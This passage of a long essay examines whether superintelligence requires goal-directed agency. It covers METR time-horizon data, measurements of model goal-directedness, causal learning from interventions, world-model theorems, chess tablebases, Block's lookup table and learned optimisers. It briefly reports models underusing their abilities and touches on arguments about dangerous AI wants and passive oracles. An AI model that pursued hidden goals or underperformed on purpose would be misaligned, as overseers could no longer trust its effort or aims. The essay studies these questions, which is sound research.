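Jebari and Lundborg argued that an AI can be superintelligent with respect to a narrow set of desires without being a general agent, meaning one that can act in many kinds of situation. They quoted Legg and Hutter as defining intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve "its goals", but Ngo pointed out that Legg and Hutter wrote "goals", without "its". If "its" is included, an agent whose only goal is never to act would achieve it almost everywhere, and a rock with the goal of behaving like a rock would be superintelligent. Under the original wording, an agent has to be able to achieve a wide variety of goals,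 so a narrow specialist doesn't qualify.

They also distinguished productive from unproductive desires. They said a robot vacuum cleaner only follows instructions that usually result in a clean room, so it does not literally try to clean the room. Ngo agreed about the robot but thought it clearer to say that it has no desires, so the dispute up to this point is mostly about words.

They disagree more substantially about where desires come from. Jebari and Lundborg held that an AI whose desires belong to one field cannot acquire desires in another, because desires can only be reinforced from within. Ngo replied that training changes a system from outside. Before training, a program for the strategy game StarCraft has no desires, and afterwards it has whatever desires it needs to win. In the same way, he argued, a developer could turn a narrow system into a general agent by training it in a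 sufficiently varied environment. Ngo's argument does not imply that every intelligent system must go through such training, and he agreed that researchers need to separate agency from intelligence, which he thought would mean moving beyond Legg and Hutter's definition.

Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that people may define intelligence differently. Their site says that the stock market, which predicts short-term share prices, and the chess program Stockfish, which steers chess games, each do part of what intelligence does. So their definition allows prediction without much steering in a narrow field. But they claim that no one will get superhuman results across hard, open-ended tasks from a system that doesn't steer. Unlike their definition, that claim could turn out to be false.

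### AI that finishes longer tasks

Evidence on this has grown since 2023, because AI now does much longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs the AI on each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long an AI can work by itself. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

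METR put the horizon of GPT-2, from 2019, at two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes in early 2025, GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes that August, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached around 12 hours in February 2026. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

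Estimates of the longest time horizons are the least certain. In January 2026, METR's collection had 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. By May it was warning that the collection gave unreliable figures above 16 hours. A tenfold increase in time horizon is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

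Models do less well at everyday work than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons, the length of tasks that models can complete, at an 80 per cent success rate. The horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal figures and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

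These results support the weaker part of Soares's argument. METR excludes tasks that someone could split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. An AI that completes such a task has kept returning to a target despite surprises, which counts as wanting in Soares's behaviourist sense.

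METR's results do not settle Yudkowsky's disagreement with Christiano, because METR tests each model inside a scaffold that gives it tools and manages its steps. The combined system pursues whatever goal the task sets, so showing that the model had a goal of its own would take other evidence. Because the models still make errors of judgement, Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that the hardest tasks, where they expect the strongest wants, are yet to come.

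### Measurements of goal-directedness

A long time horizon could reflect greater knowledge, greater persistence or both. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, who include Shah, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities for the goal it receives:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{S_{\text{actual}}-S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{full}}-S_{\text{random}}}$$

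Here $S_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average score on a task, $S_{\text{random}}$ is the average score from acting at random, and $S_{\text{full}}$ is the average score the model would get if it made full use of its ability. A goal-directedness of 1 means the model makes full use of its ability, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks involve toy blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, with an error of around 10 per cent each time. Choosing blocks at random gives an average tower of 15 centimetres. If a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 18 but it achieves only 17, its goal-directedness is $(17-15)/(18-15)$, or about 0.67. To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested it separately on smaller jobs, such as finding the height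 of one block, and then simulated how well it would do if it applied the same skill to the whole task.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, usually because they took too few measurements. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and the more goal-directed ones were mostly more willing to rebuild a tower of 15 blocks after it collapsed. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but still not fully so.

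Models with greater ability were not always more goal-directed in these tests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when building was part of a larger task. This is evidence against treating ability and goal-directedness as a single property. It also gives developers a reason to increase goal-directedness, since the models lost points by not trying hard enough. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use their measure as a training target. They left out models trained to reason at length because those models kept inventing the environment's replies, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The tests also measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, not any other goals a model might have.

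Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through grids of 7 to 15 squares a side towards a goal square. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

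The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often with the key on the grid (71 per cent of the time) than without it (76 per cent). The model was drawn to something that is normally a means to an end, even when it served no purpose. This may simply be because language models have learned from stories and games that keys are worth having, and a tendency to pick up keys is very different from a drive to acquire resources.

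Arghal and colleagues trained small networks to read the model's internal activity. They could recover a rough map showing the model's position and the goal, along with plans several moves long. The model's choices mostly fitted this map, even where the map was wrong. After the model reasoned in words, the broader map faded and information about the next move became clearer. So this model represents a goal and plans towards it, at least when a prompt supplies the goal. The method might help with the test Christiano proposed, by showing whether a model keeps track of a target that nobody gave it.

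Soares's argument suggests that systems which handle longer tasks should pursue their targets more consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined the consistency of mistakes. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same mistake repeated, and variance, which is scatter from one attempt to the next:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

An archer who always hits 3 centimetres left of the target has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. One who hits 3 centimetres left half the time and 3 centimetres right the other half has the same squared error, but all of it is variance. An AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal would resemble the first archer.

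Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This held even between long and short attempts at the same question, so question difficulty doesn't fully explain it. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

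That conclusion fits Soares's picture poorly, but it concerns only the attempts that fail. If a model completes 99 per cent of its tasks and fails at random in the rest, variance accounts for a high share of its error, but the model is still very good at steering outcomes. The study also measured bias relative to the correct answer to a set task, so a model that did the task well to serve a goal of its own would show no bias. Developers can also reduce the random errors. In the study, combining several attempts at the same question made the errors more consistent, so an agent whose scaffold compares many attempts before acting could be more consistent than the model alone.

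## The view that intelligence has to be learned by acting

Someone who accepts that a capable system need not want anything could still think that only an agent can become capable. On this view, a superintelligence must know things that nobody has written down, and a system can discover them only by trying actions and seeing what happens. The argument is about how a system learns, so it would apply even to one that only answered questions afterwards.

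### The case for experience

The best-known version of this argument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped to found reinforcement learning. They accept that a system can become competent at many tasks by imitating people, but think imitation alone is unlikely to make it superhuman in many important fields. They argue that developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will, and that this data cannot contain theorems nobody has proved. They conclude that a system needs a source of data that improves as it does, which its own interactions with an environment can provide.

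Proponents of this view use AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, as their main example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then produced 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also want training to use real results instead of expert opinion. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it will mark down a good idea that looks wrong, so a system trained on those ratings cannot learn to make better recipes than the expert can recognise. If people bake the cake and report how it tastes, the expert's judgement no longer limits the system.

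Silver and Sutton also imagine training a system on human reasoning from earlier periods. A system trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton conclude that a system that couldn't test ideas this way would become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

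The thought experiment is a stronger objection to imitating what people believed than to learning from what they measured. Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's measurements to discover that planets move in ellipses, although Brahe believed that the Sun went round the Earth. Neither man could experiment on a planet. A predictor trained on measurements could likewise reach conclusions that the people who took the measurements would have rejected.

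AlphaProof's environment was also another program, and its attempts at proofs changed nothing outside the computer. Its success therefore shows the value of generating and testing many attempts, which need not involve acting on the wider world. Genewein and colleagues expect that data from simulations and real-world interaction may make up for a shortage of good human data, so they share much of Silver and Sutton's optimism about such data.

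### Understanding grounded in a living body

Supporters of active inference, the theory that treats goals as predictions an organism works to make true, have a different reason for thinking that action matters. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues point out that an organism has to predict and control the sensations its own movements produce. Doing so constantly tests its model of the world, and they consider this testing "essential to the development of genuine understanding". Generative AI learns passively, without such tests.

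*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) defines passive training as training on data that someone other than the learner selected. In one of its examples, a robot is asked to pass a fragile cup carefully. The robot needs to know whether the cup is within reach, how to grip it and how its owner would feel if it broke. Humans learn much of this by handling things and dealing with people, and language builds on that knowledge. Many robot developers work in the opposite order, starting with a language model and then adding vision and movement.

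Some of the evidence comes from grid cells, neurons that fire in a regular hexagonal pattern as a rat moves around an enclosure. These cells give the rat a coordinate system for tracking its position as it moves. The same brain region also seems to organise more abstract information. When rats hold down a lever to change the pitch of a sound, neurons in this region respond at particular pitches, and brain scans show a similar pattern when people compare fictional characters by competence and popularity. Abstract thought may therefore reuse circuits that evolved for navigation.

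This is evidence about how animals came to think, and it does not rule out other routes. Pezzulo and colleagues also report that much of the system is in place before an animal starts exploring, and that action then calibrates it. Evolution supplied that starting point, so even a rat begins with a model it did not build through its own actions.

A stronger version of the view makes agency part of intelligence itself. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the intelligence of living beings as "inherently autonomous, goal-directed, and actively learning". In the enactive tradition in philosophy, which locates the mind in a living body's interactions with its surroundings, *The Problem of Meaning* argues that the information in a computer has meaning for its users but not for the computer itself. The paper suggests that an artificial agent might have a meaningful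 world if it regulated itself in the way active inference describes, though a critic could object that this would only be a model of autonomy.

The claim about meaning may be right without limiting what a predictor can do. Superintelligence is usually defined by performance, and engineers can use a correct forecast that a bridge will collapse whether or not the forecast means anything to the system that made it.

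Some researchers in the active inference community also doubt that AI needs agents. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, object that active inference uses human terms such as "beliefs" and "preferences" for what may be ordinary physical or statistical processes. They recommend research on world models and on intelligence that arises from the dynamics of a whole system. They criticize concepts and propose research, but they do not show that such systems would match agents.

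### Seeing and doing

The experience argument rests on a precise claim from the theory of causation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others. Intervening in a system can provide information that no amount of watching it would.

Suppose half the people in a country have a certain protein in their blood. Of those who have it, 80 per cent also have a disease, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. The protein might cause the disease, or the disease might cause the body to make the protein. Both explanations fit the records exactly, but they disagree about what would happen if everyone took a drug that removed the protein:

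| | Protein causes disease | Disease causes protein |
|---|---|---|
| People with both | 40% | 40% |
| People with the protein only | 10% | 10% |
| People with the disease only | 10% | 10% |
| People with neither | 40% | 40% |
| Disease rate after the drug | 20% | 50% |

If the protein is the cause, the drug lowers everyone's risk to that of people who never had it. If the protein is only a symptom, the drug removes the symptom and half the population stays ill. Pearl's notation marks the difference with the word "do":

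$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{no protein})=0.2\ \text{in both cases}$$

$$P(\text{disease}\mid do(\text{no protein}))=0.2\ \text{or}\ 0.5$$

The first line describes people who happen to lack the protein, and the second describes people after someone has removed it. More records of untreated people would never distinguish between the two explanations. A predictor that assigned them equal probability should forecast a disease rate of 35 per cent after the drug, even though the true rate must be either 20 or 50 per cent. A trial on a few hundred people would show which explanation is right.

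### When a model takes its own choices as evidence

A predictor that starts to act can also mistake its own actions for evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without that information, so it picks a box at random. Because every opened box in its data held the prize, it predicts with certainty that this one does too, when the correct probability is one half.

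Ortega and colleagues call this mistake self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was because the expert knew its location. The model doesn't know, so it should treat its own choice as an intervention, not as evidence, and learn only from what happens next.

In another of their examples, one of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose that a model imitating the expert plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The chance that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20 per cent to

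$$\frac{0.2\times0.25}{0.2\times0.25+0.8\times0.75}\approx 8\%$$

If the model mistakes its own play for the expert's, it also counts the choice of machine as evidence:

$$\frac{0.2\times0.6\times0.25}{0.2\times0.6\times0.25+0.8\times0.1\times0.75}\approx 33\%$$

Losing has made the model more confident in machine 3 than it was before it played. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds with each method. The deluded model mostly played a wrong machine in two runs, while the corrected model found the best machine in all three.

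They correct the mistake in training by having an expert show what they would have done in each situation the model gets itself into. Recordings alone generally cannot correct it, because the expert may have acted on information that the recordings leave out. The problem is small when the model's observations reveal what the expert knew. It does not arise for a predictor that only forecasts other people's choices, so it gives a reason to doubt that imitation makes good agents but not to think that a predictor must act.

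### Learning from other people's experiments

A predictor can learn from the drug trial without running it. If researchers publish what happened when they removed the protein, anyone who reads the report can tell the two explanations apart. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* against Pearl, who had argued that a system that only fits observed data can never get beyond correlations. They reply that experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional, meaning they record the effects of deliberate changes, even for someone who only reads the paper.

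They also tested whether a system could learn how to experiment from recordings alone. Their main experiment used five variables, A to E, with a new set of causal links in every round. An expert changed each variable in turn, worked out the links from the results, and chose the best way to raise a particular variable. A neural network learned by imitating recordings of the expert in which D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then gave the network control in new rounds where D was the strongest influence on E. It ran its own experiments, discovered the link and got close to the best possible score. Its choices matched the ideal ones much better than strategies based on correlations did.

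Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. Chinchilla had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After seeing four examples covering two of these features, it could also solve cases that depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

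These results do not contradict Ortega and colleagues. The expert in the five-variable experiment had no hidden knowledge of the links, so the network had access to everything the expert's choices depended on. The systems were also tiny compared with the real world, and the network still had to intervene during the test to learn how each new system worked. Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies in general, but they showed that even the skill of experimenting can be learned partly by watching.

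AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements, so it is a counterexample to any claim that a system must always gather its own data to reach superhuman ability. Silver and Sutton can reply that few fields have such good records, and that even structural biology had them only because researchers spent decades making measurements.

### World models inside agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent which reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design or training. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world can serve as its own model. The proof does not establish the converse, that a system containing such a model must be an agent.

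The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent must have at least two possible actions and be able to get from any state to any other, and the rules must stay the same over time. Let $p$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and let $q$ be the estimate of it that someone can extract from the agent's choices. The theorem limits the error:

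$$|q-p|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\;p\,(1-p)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. An agent with $\delta=0.1$ succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. If an event has a true probability of one half, an agent with $\delta=0.1$ and $n=101$ must contain an estimate of that probability that is correct to within about 7.5 percentage points. With $n=1{,}001$, the maximum error falls to about 2.4 points. For rare events, the estimate may be much less accurate relative to the true probability. If that probability is one in a thousand and $n=101$, the maximum error is almost five times the probability itself.

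Extraction works by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and seeing which way it chooses. Suppose someone wants to know how often a robot slips on a ramp. The robot must press one of two buttons and then climb the ramp 100 times. If it pressed the left button, it succeeds by slipping at most 30 times, and if it pressed the right button, it succeeds by slipping more often than that. A competent robot presses the button that gives it the better chance. Repeating the test with other thresholds until the robot's choice changes reveals approximately how often it slips, even if nobody can inspect its internals.

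Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the extracted models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The agents had learned from records of random actions. These actions were interventions, but nobody had chosen them in order to learn anything.

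The theorem shows that capable agents must have world models, but not that only agents can have them. Every good taxi driver knows the streets, but so can someone who doesn't drive. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain a world model. They suggest that their method could help proposals for passive oracles, because people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check plans. However, someone would have to build the agent first, with the risks that passive oracles are meant to avoid.

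The theorem also does not imply that the agent knows every causal relationship in its environment. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can achieve goals very well in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, as with the protein and the disease. It needs that knowledge when the environment changes.

### What training to act does to prediction

Training early language models to act made them worse at predicting text. If acting were the only way to learn about the world, such training might be expected to improve their predictions. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, compared versions of Llama 2 and OLMo trained only to predict text with versions that developers had trained further on human preferences. The preference-trained versions were worse at predicting text in all nine collections tested, including collections of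 conversations with assistants. They remained worse even after both versions had extra training on the same kind of text.

Li and colleagues think the reason is that an agent benefits from making its own future predictable. When they asked a preference-trained model the same question 100 times, the answers tended to share whole phrases in the same order. This predictability helps a model write long, coherent answers, but it makes the model poor at predicting what people might write. If a text could continue in two equally likely ways, the best predictor gives each a probability of 50 per cent and has an average error of 1 bit. A model that gives one of them 99 per cent has an average error of about 3.3 bits.

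They argue that some trade-off is unavoidable for a model of fixed size, and suggest giving an agent a separate world model to consult. The experiments do not fully support that conclusion, because they cover only a few models that are now old and one kind of training, which rewarded answers that people liked rather than results in the world. Silver and Sutton criticise that kind of training, so the experiments do not test their claim. The results do suggest that anyone who wants the best possible predictor should be wary of getting it by training an agent.

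### Who has to act

The protein example shows that some knowledge requires an intervention, but the mathematics is the same whoever intervenes. Occasionally nobody has to. If some people inherit by chance a gene variant that stops their bodies making the protein, the variant has much the same effect as the drug, and a predictor could learn from their medical records. More often someone has to run a trial, and the predictor can learn from the result just as well as the person who ran it.

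A system has to act for itself to acquire some skills. No existing record describes how a newly built robot hand slips on wet glass, so the hand's controller will probably have to practise. A superintelligence that forecasts and explains needs the results of experiments, including many that nobody has yet thought of running, but it does not need to control a hand.

The choice of experiments is therefore the hardest part to separate from agency. People could choose the experiments themselves, or the scaffold that Bengio and colleagues propose could use a fixed rule, such as running the trial for which the leading explanations' predictions differ most. A system that follows this rule chooses actions for the knowledge it expects to gain, so the predictor and the scaffold together have some agency even if the predictor alone has none. Even this narrow goal is not automatically safe. The two explanations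 of the disease give predictions that differ by 30 percentage points if doctors remove the protein from everyone, and by the same amount if they give it to everyone. A rule that counted only information would rank the two trials equally, although giving everyone the protein could make healthy people ill.

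## Whether finding answers in a description takes an agent

Choosing the next experiment requires finding a rare good option among many poor ones, and so does using a description of the world. A sufficiently complete description would contain a cure for every curable disease, but also every treatment that fails. Defenders of non-agentic superintelligence think ordinary computation can find the cures. Yudkowsky and Soares think finding them takes the same steering that makes agents dangerous.

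### Listing, weighting and selecting

Listing means producing the possibilities, weighting means giving each one a probability, and selecting means keeping those that meet a criterion, such as being a valid proof. The example of a library of short texts shows how much each contributes to finding an answer.

With 26 letters and a space, there are $27^{1000}$, or about $10^{1431}$, texts of 1,000 characters. That is roughly 170 words, enough for the key step of a proof or the recipe for a drug. A short program could list them all, including the best advice of that length on any subject. As with Borges's Library of Babel, though, picking out one text takes as much information as the text itself holds:

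$$\log_2 27^{1000}=1000\times\log_2 27\approx 4{,}755\text{ bits}$$

Weighting helps a great deal because English is predictable. A language model that averages one bit per character can encode a typical 1,000-character text in about 1,000 bits, which in effect narrows the library to about $2^{1000}$, or $10^{301}$, plausible texts. These still include fluent proofs with a mistake in the middle and well-written recipes for drugs that don't work, because the model's probabilities reflect what people are likely to write.

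Someone has to select a working recipe from the texts the model produces. Suppose one in $2^{40}$ texts sampled from the model passes a test of usefulness. Finding one would take about 1.1 trillion tests on average, which would take 13 days on a computer that ran a million tests a second but three billion years in a laboratory that ran one a day.

| Operation | Bits of narrowing | Texts left |
|---|---|---|
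| Listing | 0 | $2^{4755}$ |
| Weighting | 3,755 | $2^{1000}$ |
| Selecting | 40 | $2^{960}$ |

The last 960 bits don't matter, because they only distinguish between texts that all pass. Weighting provides 99 per cent of the useful narrowing, which fits the view that a good predictor supplies most of what an intelligent system needs. But each bit left to selection doubles the number of tests. Listing all the texts doesn't narrow the search, so a list isn't intelligent just because it is complete.

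A trillion tests are necessary only if a failure gives no clue about what to try next. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the creationist claim that evolution is like a tornado assembling a Boeing 747 in a junkyard. A tornado might eventually assemble one, but the expected wait grows exponentially with the number of parts. Evolution can often find good solutions in a number of steps that grows far more slowly, because it builds on partial successes. If a text's usefulness depended on 40 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, a tester who could check and fix them one by one would need only about 80 tests.

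### Answers that nobody has worked out

An ideal predictor could do the selecting itself. If someone asked it for a text on the condition that the text passes the test, it would give no probability to any text that fails, so the first sample would be an answer. But the mathematics of the ideal predictor leaves out the computation needed to calculate those probabilities. A real network might have learned a shortcut to good answers. If it hasn't, either the network or something outside it has to search.

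A description can determine an answer exactly and leave nearly all the work of finding it still to be done. Aaronson's example is the first prime larger than $2^{43{,}112{,}609}-1$, which was the largest known prime in 2011. That description picks out exactly one number, and a programmer could easily write a program that was certain to print it eventually. But nobody would have said the number was known, because there was no efficient method guaranteed to find it.

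Mathematical proofs have the same feature, since a computer can quickly check each line of a proposed proof but may take far longer to find one. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. If P equals NP, a computer could find a proof of reasonable length in a reasonable time whenever one existed. The logician Kurt Gödel saw this consequence, stated here in Aaronson's modern terms. The problem was still open in early December 2026. Most experts expect the answer to be no, in which case some searches will still take a lot of computation for predictors and agents alike, because the amount needed does not depend on whether the system has aims.

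### Chess endgames as a complete description

Chess has real complete descriptions, though only of very small worlds. An endgame tablebase covers every position with a certain number of pieces and records the result if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build one by working backwards from checkmate:

1. List every position with a particular set of pieces. A king and queen against a lone king gives fewer than 40,000.
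2. Mark the positions where Black is in checkmate.
3. Mark the positions where White can move to a marked one.
4. Mark the positions where Black can move, but every move leads to a marked one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no new positions turn up.

The program finds Black's wins in the same way, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so programmers have to build the smaller tables first.

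Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free table for seven pieces in 2018. It took five months to generate, according to *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* (revoof, 2018), an announcement on the chess site Lichess. The table covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. That is about 0.35 bits per position, which is possible because similar positions often have the same result. In one position, Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before White makes a winning capture.

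A complete table for eight pieces would cover about 90 times as many positions as one for seven. Lichess' *Op1* (2025) describes a partial table that takes up about 69 terabytes and covers 1.3 per cent of the eight-piece positions. It includes only those where at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path. About half the eight-piece endgames that people actually reach are of this kind, so the table has about half the practical value of a complete one. Choosing positions by how often they come up is a form of weighting.

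A table for the whole game of chess is far out of reach. In *John's Chess Playground*, John Tromp estimates that chess has about $4.8\times10^{44}$ legal positions, $10^{30}$ times as many as the seven-piece table. He explained on the forum TalkChess that the estimate comes from a random sample of two million positions, each of which he and others showed to be legal or impossible.

With one more line of code, a program can use a table to play perfectly. In a winning position, it chooses the winning move that leaves the shortest distance to victory. In a drawn position it keeps the draw, and in a lost one it delays defeat as long as possible. Without the distance, the program could move among winning positions forever without making progress. The seven-piece table measures the distance to the next winning capture, pawn move or checkmate, so a program using it gets the best possible result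 but not always the fastest checkmate.

The table alone is not an agent because it selects no moves, but with the rule it forms a very simple agent that chooses each move for its outcome. A different rule could use the same table to aim for lost positions, so the table does not determine the player's goal. However, the rule can be short only because the program that built the table had already compared the moves. If the table only listed legal positions, the player would have to make those comparisons.

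Nobody would call the rule intelligent, and the building program has no plans and uses no chess strategy. But together they play these endings better than any human, so superhuman answers can be found without an agent, though finding them does require a search. This search was possible only because chess endings have fixed rules, few pieces and a known set of final positions.

### A table that could hold a conversation

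If a table can play perfect endgames without intelligence, perhaps another could hold a perfect conversation without it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) imagines such a machine. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line.

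The machine would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by exchanging typed messages. But Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it beforehand. Block compares this to someone who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

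One objection is that this reasoning would rule out intelligence in any machine, since people design them all. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence. He admits that he can't say exactly how rich the processing must be for intelligence, but argues that one machine that clearly lacks this richness is enough to refute a definition based only on behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* objects that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

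The chess tables make it harder to say where the intelligence lies. No programmer thought of the 1,034 half-moves, so the table's skill does not reproduce the programmers' own thinking in the way that the pun does. Exhaustive computation produced answers that nobody had known. Such a table could have superhuman performance, which is how researchers usually define superintelligence, without anyone involved being superhumanly intelligent. Block's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a static description would be intelligent than that it would be useful.

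Aaronson's concern is the size of the table. He assumes that two people need to exchange at most $10^{20}$ bits, which he considers a generous limit, before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table of every possible exchange up to that length would be finite, so no theorem about what computers can never calculate rules out a computer reproducing the conversation in principle. But each extra bit doubles the number of possible histories, so the table would not fit in the observable universe.

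Perhaps every program that can pass the test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this, and anyone who thinks the brain works like an efficient computer has a reason to reject it. He also mentions a suggestion by the mathematician Gil Kalai that an efficient program might exist but take exponential effort to find. In that case, the long search would happen during development, and the finished program could answer quickly.

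*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) replies that a lookup table only shows that enough memory can replace most computation, and doubts that this matters to the philosophy of mind. That may be right about what a mind is, but nobody can build a superintelligence this way, because the memory it would need does not exist. A system that answers open-ended questions has to work out most of its answers when people ask, as a compact model does, instead of looking them up in a static map of all histories.

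### Searching on a chart and steering at sea

Finding answers often involves search, which selects by a criterion. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger, one of its authors, said the criterion of such a search becomes "an objective of sorts". If having an objective makes a system an agent, then any predictor that searches is an agent.

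Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds of optimisation, selection and control, and points out that this definition covers only selection. In selection, a program can try any option, see how good it is and go back to try another, and only the final choice counts. In control, a system follows a single path, and each step changes what it can do next. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. A sailor uses selection when he compares routes on a chart at home, and control when he makes the voyage, which he can do only once.

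Optimisation power is based on how small a share of outcomes is at least as good as the one achieved. It is easier to apply to selection, because an observer can list the options and compare the chosen option with a random one. The sailor's actual voyage has no such list, so the observer must decide which other voyages were possible.

Powerful controllers usually have selection inside them. A chess program can't take back a move in a real game, but it compares many continuations before moving. Demski considers such a controller clearly agent-like, and suspects that agent-like behaviour begins before that stage. Control can also occur inside selection. If each test takes a long time, a good search program must choose carefully what to test next, because it can't recover time spent on a bad choice. It then contains a small controller that aims to find a good option quickly.

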